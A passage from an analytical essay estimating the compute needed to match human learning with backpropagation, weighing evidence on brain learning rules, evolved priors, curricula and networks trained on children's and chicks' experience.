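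Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026), in *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, offer an explanation for why feedback alignment struggles in deep networks. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how many substantially different directions the weight changes took during training, out of a maximum of 100. Backpropagation came close to 100, while feedback alignment stayed below 20 and ended at 12. With feedback alignment, the upper layers aligned with the feedback weights but the lower layers didn't, possibly because the network kept making nearly the same change.

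They then switched to Muon, an optimizer that gives every direction in a weight change equal strength. With four convolutional layers, feedback alignment improved from 59.5% to 69.5%, and its accuracy no longer fell with depth. When they instead kept only the two or five strongest directions, feedback alignment failed badly, while backpropagation worked almost as well as before.

This may conflict with another finding by Cheon and colleagues, that noise training concentrated their networks' weights in fewer directions, which they credit with helping the networks cope with unfamiliar images. They measured the weights, whereas the other study measured changes to the weights. Still, a prenatal phase that simplifies the weights might help a shallow network and hold back a deep one. Cheon and colleagues haven't tested convolutional networks, so the question is open.

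Real brains may not be very well prepared either. *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry* (2024) estimates the agreement between forward and feedback connections from experimental data. In its simulation, 31% of connected pairs of neurons have connections in both directions, and the strengths of those connections have a correlation of 0.36. Across all connected pairs, the angle between forward and feedback weights is 78°, an alignment of about 0.2. If a brain used feedback alignment with weights like these, an error that crossed one layer would be about 25 times less effective than an exact one, by the earlier formula. The estimate is rough and depends on its assumptions, but it doesn't suggest that prenatal activity leaves forward and feedback connections closely matched.

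The brain could also use noise to adjust the feedback weights instead of the forward ones. *Learning efficient backprojections across cortical hierarchies in real time* (2022) describes a model in which noise changes faster than sensory signals, so synapses can separate the two and learn the feedback weights while the network is in use. This would correct the learning rule throughout life, so a special phase before birth would matter much less.

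### Retinal waves as training data

Unlike Cheon and colleagues' noise, the waves in a mouse's retina have content. This has led to the more ambitious proposal that evolution has tuned spontaneous activity to be good training data. The idea that evolution pretrains the brain rests on this proposal. A rat's visual system gets almost no real data for two weeks after birth, and if it started learning from scratch then, the rat would have poor vision just as it begins to move around. Tuned activity could even be better than real images, because it can progress from coarse patterns to fine ones as circuits mature, while the outside world doesn't adapt to an animal's stage of development. The cortex also changes more easily early in life, so early input could have an outsized effect.

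The main objection is that the waves contain too little information to replace much experience. Ten days at one wave a minute comes to about 14,400 waves. If each took 100 bits to describe (an invented figure), the total would be 180 kilobytes, which is less than one second of the hour of streaming video that Zador compares the genome to. On this view, the waves speed up development by perhaps a few days, and babies still have to learn from real experience that hidden objects continue to exist, as well as everything about language. Unlike a good architecture, which helps throughout life, prenatal data helps only near the start.

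Saving ten days would hardly affect the compute estimate, since ten days is less than a thousandth of the 32 years in Cotra's figure. The waves' computation is also negligible.

The objection about the shortage of bits may well be right about the waves' content, but a little information, or even none about the task, can still help learning. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, ten inherited bits made learning a thousand times faster, and training on noise helped in Cheon and colleagues' work even though the noise contained no information about images. Training data can improve how a network learns as well as what it knows, and an improvement in how it learns could last for years.

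Other evidence for the proposal is ambiguous. Recordings published in 2011 showed that spontaneous activity resembles the activity that real scenes produce, and that the resemblance grows as animals mature. This fits the idea that spontaneous activity serves as practice data. But if the two kinds of activity are so similar, real scenes might provide equally good practice, and the waves' only advantage would be that they arrive earlier.

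*ReWaRD* pretrained convolutional networks on simulated retinal waves. The networks developed features that closely match those in the human primary visual cortex, and their performance improved about as much as with a state-of-the-art pretraining method. This is good evidence that networks can learn something useful from wave-like images. But these networks were trained by backpropagation, so the result bears more on whether lifetime compute is too low an estimate than on whether waves make up for a weaker learning rule.

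To settle the disagreement, researchers could pretrain copies of one network on equal numbers of tuned waves, untuned noise inputs and natural images, then count how many real images each copy needs to reach a given accuracy. If tuned waves beat natural images and the advantage persists through later training, the waves evolution tuned provide a benefit that experience can't. If the networks soon reach similar accuracy, the waves only speed up early learning. Running the experiment with both backpropagation and feedback alignment would also show whether the waves help feedback alignment, the weaker rule, more.

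Tools for tuning such data already exist. *Evolving Self-Assembling Neural Networks* (2024) gives its networks a phase of spontaneous activity before they receive any real input. An outer loop can adjust the average level of that activity, how it varies across the inputs, and how quickly it changes. With four inputs, the generator of this activity has only 24 adjustable numbers, so its description would easily fit in a genome. The equivalent experiment in animals is much harder because it would mean replacing the retina's waves with realistic images, and the retina keeps producing waves regardless.

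### Maturing in stages

Brain areas and senses also develop at different times. O'Reilly and colleagues built a simulation of the visual cortex with a "where" pathway, which follows an object's location, and a "what" pathway, which identifies it. The network learned by predicting what it would see next. When both pathways were connected from the start, it failed to learn anything useful. It succeeded when the "what" pathway joined after the "where" pathway had finished learning. Some biological evidence supports a similar order in real brains.

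A plausible reason is that the two pathways learn from the same prediction error. A prediction can be wrong about where an object is or what it is. While location is unpredictable, most of the error concerns location and provides very little information to the "what" pathway. Once the "where" pathway works, the remaining error is mainly about identity.

The schedule determines whether the network learns at all, which is the strongest kind of benefit a schedule could have. It may be making up for the fact that O'Reilly's rule only approximates the gradient. But an exact gradient would also mix both kinds of error, so backpropagation might need the same schedule. Training the identical network by backpropagation, with both pathways connected from the start, would test this. If that network learns, the schedule compensates for O'Reilly's rule; if it fails, the schedule solves a problem that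 both rules share.

Newborns have blurry vision that sharpens gradually. In 2018, Vogelsang and colleagues tested whether this is an advantage by training convolutional networks to recognize faces, some with blurred pictures first and sharp ones later. These networks recognized faces across a wide range of blur, while networks trained only on sharp pictures did poorly on blurred ones. Starting with blurred pictures also produced first-layer detectors that covered larger areas, which may lead a network to use the overall arrangement of a face. Children who have cataracts removed late miss the blurry stage, because their eyesight right after surgery is often sharper than a newborn's. That could contribute to their lasting difficulty with faces.

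The networks learned by backpropagation, so the study doesn't compare learning rules. A rough calculation suggests that whether blur helps a weaker rule catch up with backpropagation depends on which rule the brain uses. Suppose blurring reduces an image from 1,024 independent values to 64, a factor of 16. In the linear network that Werfel and colleagues analyzed, exact gradient descent and a rule that perturbs units would then both learn 16 times faster. A rule that perturbs weights would learn 256 times faster, because its training time grows with the square of the number of inputs. Blur would therefore narrow the gap with backpropagation 16-fold for weight perturbation but leave it unchanged for unit perturbation. The real effect would be smaller, since neighboring pixels in sharp images are already similar and the network still has to learn the fine detail later.

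### Easy examples first

Jeffrey Elman's 1993 experiments on "starting small" are the classic case for a training curriculum. He trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language. Some sentences contained embedded clauses, so the network had to retain whether a subject was singular or plural across several intervening words. The network failed when it was trained on the full language from the beginning, but succeeded when it started with simple sentences and gradually received more complicated ones.

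Elman also tried keeping the sentences the same and limiting the network's memory instead. He wiped its memory every few words at first, then gradually let it remember for longer, and this worked too. A child's short memory might therefore help them learn language by filtering out sentences that are too hard to learn from. A gradual increase in memory would be easy to inherit, because it doesn't require a teacher to choose the sentences.

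Six years later, Douglas Rohde and David Plaut found the opposite. Their networks learned similar languages well from the full range of sentences, and delaying the complicated ones often made the results worse. The disadvantage of delaying them grew when Rohde and Plaut made the languages more realistic by restricting which nouns could go with which verbs, since those restrictions give a network extra clues about how the parts of a long sentence fit together. They suspected that Elman's network had failed because its starting weights were too small. Liu and colleagues also found that the size of the starting weights matters a great deal in recurrent networks, which makes this explanation easy to believe. Rohde and Plaut also argued that recurrent networks learn short, simple patterns first even without a staged curriculum.

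Both sets of experiments used an approximate learning rule. The networks received their own previous activity as an input, but errors didn't travel back through earlier time steps. Rohde and Plaut's networks did fine without the schedule despite having much the same limitation, which counts against the idea that the schedule in Elman's original experiments made up for a weak rule.

More recent experiments use video of what babies see. In 2023, Sheybani and colleagues trained networks on video from cameras worn on infants' heads, grouped by age. The networks learned without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of the video. They did best on later tests when training began with video from the youngest infants. The researchers traced the advantage to the slower, simpler scenes those infants see, since a baby who can't yet crawl spends a lot of time looking at a few things that barely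 move.

These networks also learned by backpropagation. Slow input might give an additional advantage to a rule like O'Reilly's, which relies on good predictions of what comes next. It shouldn't give perturbation learning the same advantage, because repeating similar examples allows more averaging but doesn't reduce the total number of trials.

The order of training examples hardly matters for ordinary image recognition. In 2021, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur tested thousands of orderings, including easy examples first, hard examples first and random orders, each with the number of available examples growing gradually during training. On standard benchmarks, the benefits were marginal, and random orders did as well as the carefully chosen ones or better. The networks also learned the examples in a consistent order whatever the schedule, much as Rohde and Plaut had argued.

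Putting easy examples first did help when training time was short or when many of the labels were wrong. Both conditions could apply to a child, who has limited experience and unreliable teachers. Short training time could also make ordering more valuable for a weak rule. If a rule needs ten times as many steps as backpropagation, it has made only about a tenth of the progress after the same amount of experience, so it is still at the stage where backpropagation benefits from a good order. Ordering would then compensate for the weaker rule, but Wu and colleagues trained only with backpropagation. Repeating their comparison with feedback alignment, with the amount of training held fixed, would be an easy way to check.

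## Training networks on the experience of a chick or a child

One way to estimate how much evolved priors help is to give a network without them the same experience as a young animal. If the network learns as much as the animal, the priors would save it little experience. If it needs ten times as much experience to match the animal, the priors probably account for less than the full factor of ten, because other differences between the network and the animal also contribute.

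But if the brain has a weak learning rule, the shortfall can underestimate the value of the priors. If the priors cut the computation needed for learning by a factor of ten but the brain's weaker rule doubles it, the network needs only five times as much computation as the brain. Comparing a network with an animal is therefore a fairly direct test of whether lifetime compute is too low, but it doesn't isolate the value of the priors, which is needed for the final estimate.

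Sample efficiency is how well a learner does with a given amount of experience, and compute efficiency is how well it does with a given amount of computation. A network that matches a child after a hundred passes through the same recordings is as sample-efficient as the child but may be much less compute-efficient.

### Chicks that had seen only one object

Newborn chicks suit this comparison because they can walk on their first day and don't need a parent, which lets researchers control everything they see. Justin Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a white chamber with screens on two walls. For a week, the only object a chick saw was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, one screen showed this object, usually from a new angle, and the other showed an unfamiliar object. The chick passed a trial if it spent more time near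 the familiar object.

The chicks recognized their object from all 11 new ranges of angles. The task was hard because a new view of the familiar object could differ more from the old view, pixel by pixel, than the unfamiliar object did. Wood concluded that newborn brains come with machinery for recognizing objects from any angle.

In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network could learn the skill instead. They copied the chambers in a video game engine, moved a virtual agent around them, and recorded what it would see. Networks with random starting weights then learned from these images without labels. One of the methods, SimCLR, makes two altered copies of each image, for example by blurring it or changing its colors, and trains the network to respond similarly to the two copies and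 differently to other images.

To test a network, the researchers froze its weights and trained one extra layer to tell the two objects apart. The extra layer learned from labeled images covering 11 of the 12 ranges of angles and then had to classify images from the twelfth. Guessing would score 50%. Five learning methods, all using the same 18-layer convolutional network, scored between 68.5% and 82.6%. The number of layers made a large difference to what a network could do before it had learned anything:

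| Convolutional network | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, learning from successive frames | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers, SimCLR | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers, SimCLR | 76.1% | 80.3% |

Engineers build priors into a convolutional network through its layout. The 34-layer network scored 76% with random weights, so most of its ability came from that layout.

Vision transformers come closer to one, because they have to learn which parts of an image are next to each other. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) trained them to respond similarly to frames less than a third of a second apart. The transformers did as well as the chicks or better. Convolutional networks with the same objective beat the transformers by 7.3%, possibly because they have a built-in layout.

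The 2024 experiments also tested a weaker form of credit assignment called GreedyInfoMax, which divides a convolutional network into blocks, gives each block its own objective, and stops errors from passing between blocks. Networks trained this way also reached the chicks' level. The handicap was mild, since gradients still operate inside each block and these networks had eight times as many images as most of the others. It would be useful to train a transformer with the same restriction. If it failed where the convolutional network succeeded, the convolutional layout would be making up for the weaker credit assignment.

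### How close the networks came to the chicks

The networks' extra layer learned from thousands of labeled views of both objects, while a chick never received a label and didn't see the second object until the test. When the labeled views covered only one range of angles, the networks' scores fell but stayed well above chance.

Pandey and colleagues also ran a version of the test without labels. They trained an added decoder to redraw the images the network had learned from, then measured its errors in redrawing each object from new angles. The errors were larger for the unfamiliar object in the convolutional network and in three of the four transformers. These networks could tell the objects apart on average, which is a lower standard than choosing correctly as often as a chick.

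Another of their experiments suggests that passing the main test doesn't require learning from one object. They trained the same kinds of networks on head-camera video of adults doing everyday activities. Some did better than the networks trained in the chambers and some did worse, but overall the scores were similar. General visual features and a labeled set of test views seem to be enough to pass the test.

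*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) made the conditions fairer by letting the learner control its own movements. Artificial agents explored the virtual chambers, rewarded only by built-in curiosity, and then chose between the screens as the chicks had. They learned to stay near their object, much as chicks do, but they tended to recognize it only from familiar angles and fell far short of the chicks. So a chick's surroundings contain enough information to learn from, but a generic learner in the chick's position doesn't yet learn as much from them.

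The chicks' failures give some idea of what they inherit. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognized objects that had surfaces but failed to recognize line drawings of the same objects. Chicks also do badly if the object they grow up with moves too fast or too jerkily. An animal born with a complete ability to recognize shapes should be less sensitive to such details. Wood and his colleagues now argue that newborns inherit a general mechanism for learning from sequences of views. Engineers gave some of the networks a similar mechanism by training them on successive frames, so the comparison can't show how a network would do without it.

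### Head-camera video from children

*Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (Orhan and Lake, 2023) trained networks on video from head cameras worn by three children between 6 and 31 months old. One child provided 194 hours, and the others provided 141 and 137. Each network learned without labels, either from one child's video or from all three children's video combined.

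The networks were then tested on nine tasks, including recognizing everyday objects and places and marking the parts of an image that belong to an object. On average, they scored 65 to 70% of what a similar network achieved after training on all of ImageNet, and about the same as one trained on a tenth of it. A network with random weights scored 19%. Training on two hundred hours of short YouTube clips instead of the children's video gave a slightly better result, 75%.

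ImageNet-trained networks are an imperfect stand-in for a child. Orhan and Lake cite experiments in which four- and five-year-olds beat capable vision systems at difficult recognition tasks. The networks trained on children's video also relied too much on the background, and a related set of image-generating networks struggled with details such as a dog's legs. But all the recordings together cover only about 40 days of waking life, roughly a hundredth of a realistic amount. The networks' weaker performance could be due to the shortage of video as much as to missing priors.

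Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, added words. They trained a network to match images with transcripts of what people were saying, using 61 hours of recordings from one of the same children. When the network had to choose which of four pictures from the child's recordings matched a word, it was right 62% of the time, compared with 67% for a network trained on 400 million captioned images. With unfamiliar pictures of objects on a white background, it scored only 35%, compared with 25% for guessing. The network's task was also easier than the child's, because a child has to pick out the words from a stream of sound.

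*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results for vision. Its network learns to fill in the missing part of a video frame, given a tenth of that frame and all of a frame from less than half a second earlier. The earlier frame shows what things look like, and the visible pieces of the later frame show how they moved. The researchers probe the trained network by altering its input. If they move one small patch of a cup, for example, the network predicts which other patches will move with it, and those patches outline the cup.

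After training on 868 hours of video from 34 children, the network was over 90% accurate at judging which of two points was farther away. It marked objects about as well as some systems trained on human labels. It also scored close to 100% on most parts of a test of predicting what happens when a hand moves things on a table. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks, even when it went through the video only once, in order of the child's age.

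These are early abilities. Few tests allow a direct comparison with children, so Aw and colleagues compared their network with other AI systems. They didn't test whether the network remembers that hidden objects still exist or can learn named categories such as "dog".

The network's success also depended on its design. It did much worse with the same video when the researchers hid equal shares of both frames. V-JEPA2, another system that learns by predicting video, did very well on the hand test after its usual training but not after training on the children's recordings. Aw and colleagues compare their architecture and their fixed procedures for querying the network to innate machinery, and note that both are compact enough to fit in a genome. A good objective can evidently replace a great deal of data for a network that learns by backpropagation.

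### A child's share of words

Language is the area where networks seem to need far more experience than people. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* estimates that a child hears more than 42 million words between the ages of one and five, assuming 3,600 words an hour for eight hours a day. The estimate is meant to be conservative.

The BabyLM Challenge tests how much a network can learn from about as much language as a child hears. In *Call for Papers*, Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023) limited the training text to 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another, and chose text to resemble what children hear. Entrants could change the architecture, the training objective or the order of the text.

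*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which covers the first round, reports that large language models usually train on three to four orders of magnitude more words than a child hears, and still do worse than people on many tests. But on the challenge's own tests, the winning entries, which learned by filling in missing words, outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Attempts to teach easier text first were mostly unsuccessful, which fits the weak results for ordering training data in image recognition.

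*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that the best network in the second round combined filling in missing words with predicting the next word. The best entries were good at grammar, but on questions about how the everyday world works they did only somewhat better than chance. In another track, networks could learn from pictures as well as text, but none of the entries beat the organizers' baseline models.

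A network can therefore learn much of English grammar from roughly as many words as a child encounters, without any innate knowledge of language. This makes it unlikely that innate grammar would cut the data a well-designed network needs by a factor of a thousand. But grammar is only part of what a child learns. In most of the tests in these rounds, the network either had to pick the acceptable sentence from a pair or received further labeled training on a specific task. A five-year-old can also hold a conversation, follow instructions about real objects, and often pick up a new word from very few uses.

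### How much computation the networks used

Repeating the data can partly make up for missing experience. Pandey and colleagues estimate that if a visual system learns from its input every 100 milliseconds, a chick that sleeps half the time receives about 3 million images in its first week. Their networks trained on at most 80,000 images, about a fortieth as many, but went through them 100 times, so they processed nearly three times as many images as the chick in total.

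Repetition also matters in the BabyLM Challenge. In the second round, entries that used more training FLOP tended to score higher, so part of their apparent sample efficiency came from extra computation. *BabyLM Turns 3*, by Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, gives the rules for the 2025 round, which limited training to ten passes through the text.

Even so, the totals are small compared with the brain's. The table uses Cotra's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain, and the network figures are rough calculations from the published training details.

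| Network | Experience | Network's computation, in FLOP | Brain's computation over the same hours, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orhan and Lake, one child's video | 194 hours | At most 4 × 10²⁰ | 7 × 10²⁰ |
| Aw and colleagues, larger network | About 950 hours | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 3.4 × 10²¹ |
| Language model with 100 million weights, ten passes | 100 million words, or about 28,000 hours | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 10²³ |

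The first figure assumes that the four processors Orhan and Lake used for four days ran at full speed. The second assumes that training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each patch. Aw and colleagues trained a network with a billion weights on about 100 million pairs of frames, each divided into 2,048 patches. They equate this with 950 hours of video, which is little more than one pass through the 868 hours of recordings. The third figure is for a hypothetical entry within the BabyLM limits and assumes the same 6 FLOP per weight for each word.

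None of these networks used more computation than a brain would over the same hours. The language model could make more than a million passes through its text before it used as much as a brain. Poor sample efficiency alone therefore does not show that lifetime compute is too low an estimate of the compute needed to match human learning, because a network may be able to repeat its data many times, or train on much more of it, and still use less computation than a brain.

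These figures don't show how much compute it would take to match a child. A child's brain also controls a body, understands speech and remembers people during those hours, and the estimate of its computing speed could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. The networks also fall short of children in ways that more training passes may not fix. Orhan and Lake found that their networks' progress had leveled off by the end of training, so improving them much further would take more video, larger networks or a better design.

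### Other differences between children and networks

A child decides what to look at next, while most of these networks learn from images that somebody else collected. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether this control matters by linking pairs of kittens so that one walked around while the other rode in a basket and saw much the same things. Only the kittens that walked learned to guide their movements normally by sight. Networks trained on head-camera video get part of this benefit, since the child has already pointed the camera at something interesting, but the child's choices suit its own learning rather than the network's. But control isn't always an advantage. The agents that explored the virtual chambers for themselves did worse than the chicks, so knowing how to explore may itself be an evolved prior.

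Children also receive touch, sound and responses from other people. These probably help them learn, though adding pictures didn't help the networks in the second BabyLM round. The evidence on social response is mixed. Foushee and Srinivasan (2024), in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, studied Tseltal infants in Mexico, whose parents rarely speak to them directly. The infants still knew common nouns, and greetings they could have learned only by overhearing others. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* cites hearing children of deaf parents as evidence that exposure to speech alone isn't enough. Overhearing may work best when a child can see what the speakers are doing, which a network that reads text can't.

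Brains may also repeat their experience during sleep. In 1994, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton found that cells in a rat's hippocampus that had been active together while the rat explored tended to be active together again when it slept. If children's brains do something similar, they process each day's events more than once. Lifetime compute already includes this work because it counts all 32 years, including nights, but a comparison based only on waking hours would underestimate how much processing the child's experience receives. Aw and colleagues imitated one effect of sleep by shuffling each day's clips. This made little difference to the results, but shuffling changes only the order of the clips.

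A child could also do better than the networks because the brain has a better learning algorithm, as O'Reilly's view of the cortex would allow. Attributing the networks' whole shortfall to priors would then exaggerate their value. Orhan and Lake raise the opposite possibility, that gradient descent, which trained their networks, may be more powerful than any learning method a brain can use. A brain with the same video and no innate help might then learn less than the networks did, so children would have to rely more on innate biases than the networks' results suggest.

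## Calculating the cost of matching human learning with backpropagation

Whether lifetime compute is too low an estimate depends on how the brain's rule compares with backpropagation, and on how much the missing priors would have saved. Engineers can also search for priors and build them in, which has a cost of its own. A short formula combines all of this:

cost = L × r × p + S/n

- L is lifetime compute, about 10²⁴ FLOP.
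- The rule factor, r, is the cost of learning with backpropagation divided by the cost with the brain's rule, when both have the evolved priors.
- The prior factor, p, is the cost of learning with backpropagation without the evolved priors divided by its cost with them.
- S is the one-off cost of finding priors, and n is the number of training runs that use them.

In the first part of the formula, multiplying L by r adjusts for replacing the brain's learning rule with backpropagation, and multiplying by p then adjusts for removing the priors. If r is 0.5 and p is 10, for example, backpropagation would need 5 × 10²³ FLOP with the priors and 5 × 10²⁴ without them.

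Excluding the compute used by the search, lifetime compute understates the compute needed to match human learning only if r × p exceeds 1. For example, if exact gradients let a network learn with a tenth of the brain's compute, but lacking the brain's priors increases that compute tenfold, the network needs as much compute as the brain.

If engineers leave out a prior, the network needs more training to make up for it, so p is larger. If they find the prior and build it in, p shrinks, but the search adds to S. Suppose r is 0.1 and p is 1,000, so a network takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A search that takes 10²⁷ FLOP and finds all the missing priors would use more compute than it saved if only one network were trained. Shared among 100 networks, the search adds 10²⁵ FLOP to each and reduces the training compute for each to 10²³ FLOP, so the total per network falls by about 90%.

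Both factors compare computation rather than training steps. Backpropagation's backward pass takes about twice as much computation as its forward pass, so a rule with no backward pass could take about three times as many steps using the same amount of computation. Feedback alignment also has a backward pass, so the number of steps is a fair measure for comparing it with backpropagation.

### How compensation changes the answer

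The invented experiment with two learning rules and two starts gives all the numbers needed to calculate r and p. The second column of figures differs from the first only in how well the approximate rule does from the innate start.

| | Innate start helps the approximate rule more | Innate start helps both rules equally |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, random start | 100 | 100 |
| Backpropagation, innate start | 50 | 50 |
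| Approximate rule, random start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approximate rule, innate start | 60 | 500 |
| r | 50/60 = 0.83 | 50/500 = 0.1 |
| p | 100/50 = 2 | 100/50 = 2 |
| r × p | 1.67 | 0.2 |

If evolved priors make up for the brain's weaker learning rule, backpropagation needs 1.67 times the brain's lifetime compute to match human learning. If they don't, it needs a fifth of the brain's lifetime compute, even though the priors help backpropagation equally in both cases.

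The reason is that priors that compensate for a weak learning rule mask the advantage of exact gradients. From a random start, backpropagation is ten times as efficient as the approximate rule. Once both have priors that suit the approximate rule especially well, backpropagation is only 1.2 times as efficient. A brain with such priors learns efficiently despite its weak rule, and a network without them has only the small advantage of backpropagation to offset their absence.

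The innate start makes the approximate rule about 17 times as fast, but 17 is the wrong figure for p. The speedup is that large because the approximate rule learns so badly without the priors, a problem that engineers who use backpropagation never have. Using 17 for p and multiplying it by an r of 0.83 gives about 14, which is more than eight times too high.

It is correct to multiply the 17 by 0.1, the ratio of the two rules' costs from random starts, which gives 1.67 again. This calculation compares the same two learners through different steps, first removing the brain's priors and then replacing its learning rule.

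Mixing the two routes can also make the answer too low. For example, multiplying the 0.1 from random starts by a p of 2 gives 0.2, when the right answer is 1.67. This mistake is easy to make with real data because most experiments that compare learning rules start from random weights.

### Three cases at 10²⁴ FLOP

The values of r and p in this table are illustrations, and the costs leave out any search for priors.

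| r | p | Cost in FLOP | Lifetime compute is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 2 × 10²³ | 5 times too high |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 10²⁶ | 100 times too low |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10²⁷ | 1,000 times too low |

The first two cases have the same weak rule, but their answers differ by a factor of 500 because the priors differ in value. So knowing that the rule is weak isn't enough to tell whether lifetime compute is too low. In the last case, the brain's rule is as good as backpropagation once both have the priors. That may be because it always was or because the priors fully compensate for its weakness, but the formula gives the same result either way.

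The last result equals Cotra's lifetime anchor after her 1,000-fold shift, but her factor covers more than missing priors.

Uncertainty about the brain's computing speed moves all three compute estimates up or down together. Across the range of speeds Carlsmith mentions, even the first case could require anywhere from 2 × 10²⁰ to about 10³⁰ FLOP. But r and p can come from experiments that compare networks with each other, and the results don't depend on how fast a brain computes. It may therefore be possible to learn whether lifetime compute understates the compute needed to match human learning without knowing how large lifetime compute is.

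### Evidence on the rule factor

Measuring r requires giving both learning rules an evolved starting point. Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar's experiment comes closest to this. Its local rule matched gradient descent at learning new kinds of photograph from a few examples, which suggests an r near 1. Im and colleagues' results on handwritten digits, from networks with shortcuts between layers, also suggest this. But both studies measured accuracy rather than compute, and their tasks were far smaller than what a child learns.

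Approximate learning rules look much worse when networks start from random weights. On ImageNet, feedback alignment fell far short of backpropagation. If it could never reach the same accuracy, it would need infinite compute, and the ratio of backpropagation's compute to its own would be zero. But r can't be zero for a brain, because a brain with its evolved priors does reach human skill.

Under the relation between alignment and training steps, an r of 0.1 corresponds roughly to an alignment of 0.32, and an r of 0.5 to an alignment of 0.7. If the brain's learning rule is only moderately inaccurate, r would therefore be hard to distinguish from 1, given how uncertain the rest of the estimate is.

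r can also be greater than 1. Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar's local rule did much better than gradient descent at remembering a series of curves. If the brain's rule suits a lifetime of experience that arrives in order, replacing it with backpropagation could raise the cost.

### Evidence on the prior factor

Midler and Pan Vazquez's evolved networks give a p of about 11, subject to the missing controls. Shuvaev and colleagues' compressed picture network gives a p of about 20 for learning house numbers, and their digit network gives a p slightly below 1 for learning clothing. These are all small networks trained on tasks chosen by researchers, so the results neither support nor rule out a p of 1,000 for a human being.

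A prior that only provides a head start doesn't have a fixed p. If it saves 10²³ FLOP, p is 2 for a skill that takes another 10²³ FLOP to learn but only 1.1 for one that takes another 10²⁴. A large p over a whole childhood requires priors that keep saving compute for years, such as a good objective or a better way of exploring.

Networks trained on the experience of a chick or a child provide evidence only about the product r × p. They would settle the question if one matched all of a child's abilities and someone added up the FLOP used to train it. So far, these networks have matched only some early abilities.

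p probably also differs between skills, which makes an average misleading. Imagine that r is 1 and that a brain spends half its lifetime compute on seeing and moving, where p is 1,000, and half on everything else, where p is 1. Matching all of it costs about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly all for seeing and moving. A system that needed only the other half would cost 5 × 10²³. The division isn't so clean in a real brain, because reading, for example, depends on sight, but it shows how much turns on what "matching human learning" includes.

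### Where evolution's help might lie

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a similar distinction between skills in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He thinks there is a strong case that evolution gave people strong priors for vision, hearing and locomotion. He argues that all our ancestors needed to move well, and that a robot learning in the real world couldn't pick up a new movement nearly as fast as a person does.

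For language, mathematics and coding, he thinks evolution probably isn't the explanation. People learn mathematics and coding reliably even though neither existed until recently, so he infers that people may simply have a better learning algorithm. In the formula, p would then be near 1 for those skills and r would be above 1, contrary to the usual view that good priors make up for a weak learning rule.

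The inference is plausible, but it overlooks that a new skill can depend on abilities the learner already had. In Sutskever's own example, teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but he recalls that at five he could already recognize cars well enough to drive. Ten hours of brain activity is about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and the preceding sixteen years are about 5 × 10²³, so an estimate that counts only the lessons leaves out nearly all the learning.

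Some evolved priors might also help with learning almost any subject. Sutskever describes a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. He could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that emotions form part of a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going that lets a learner correct itself before the final result is known. If so, simple emotions inherited mostly from other mammals would still help someone learn to code.

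He adds that a learner without a value function can do anything a learner with one can, only more slowly. That is almost a definition of p. It also weakens the argument that new skills can't depend on evolved priors, since an evolved value function would speed up the learning of all of them.

Adam Marblestone, whose Asterisk essay argued for innate training signals, made a related case to Patel in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* in December 2025. He contrasted the many specialized loss functions (or cost functions) that he thinks evolution produced with the simple ones AI researchers like, such as predicting the next word. People also have instincts for winning others' respect and for learning from those who know more. A child who learns algebra to please a teacher is acting on an evolved objective, even though humans didn't evolve to do algebra.

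Marblestone doesn't claim to know how good the brain's learning rule is. He suggests that the brain might use a poor version of backpropagation that works through only a few layers, or it might use a different method altogether. If it uses the poor version, it would have to rely more on its loss functions.

Patel pointed out that a reward function may take one line of code, so a thousand of them would take up hardly any of the genome. A prior this simple could raise p a great deal, but only until engineers identified it.

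Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, is more cautious about drawing lessons for AI from animals. In October 2025, he told Patel in *AGI is still a decade away* that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, which can't be the result of practice. He thinks much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing. Engineers don't build their systems by running evolution, so he sees little reason to expect those systems to resemble animals.

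For walking, p could be enormous. But we can't learn much about the rest of the formula from zebras, because an animal that runs at birth has hardly used its learning rule.

### The cost of finding priors

Estimates of S differ mainly because people disagree about which part of AI development corresponds to a human lifetime. Cotra's genome anchor treats the genome as the network's weights, and several years of life as one of about two billion training examples.

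The alternative is to treat a lifetime as one complete training run. The strengths of an adult's synapses then correspond to a trained network's weights, and the genome corresponds to what engineers choose before training, such as the architecture, the learning rule and the learning rate. This fits the facts better because an adult brain contains a great deal of information that was never in the genome. Finding good priors then means repeating the training run with different choices until one works. As a rough guess, this would take 10 to 100 runs.

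The only basis for that guess is that large AI projects don't usually retrain their biggest models many times. Even so, it puts S in a completely different range from a rerun of evolution. The last column gives the time each search would take at the largest data center of late 2025, which could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month according to Lee (2025), *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*.

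| Search | One-off cost in FLOP | Share for each of 1,000 runs | Time at one data center |
|---|---|---|---|
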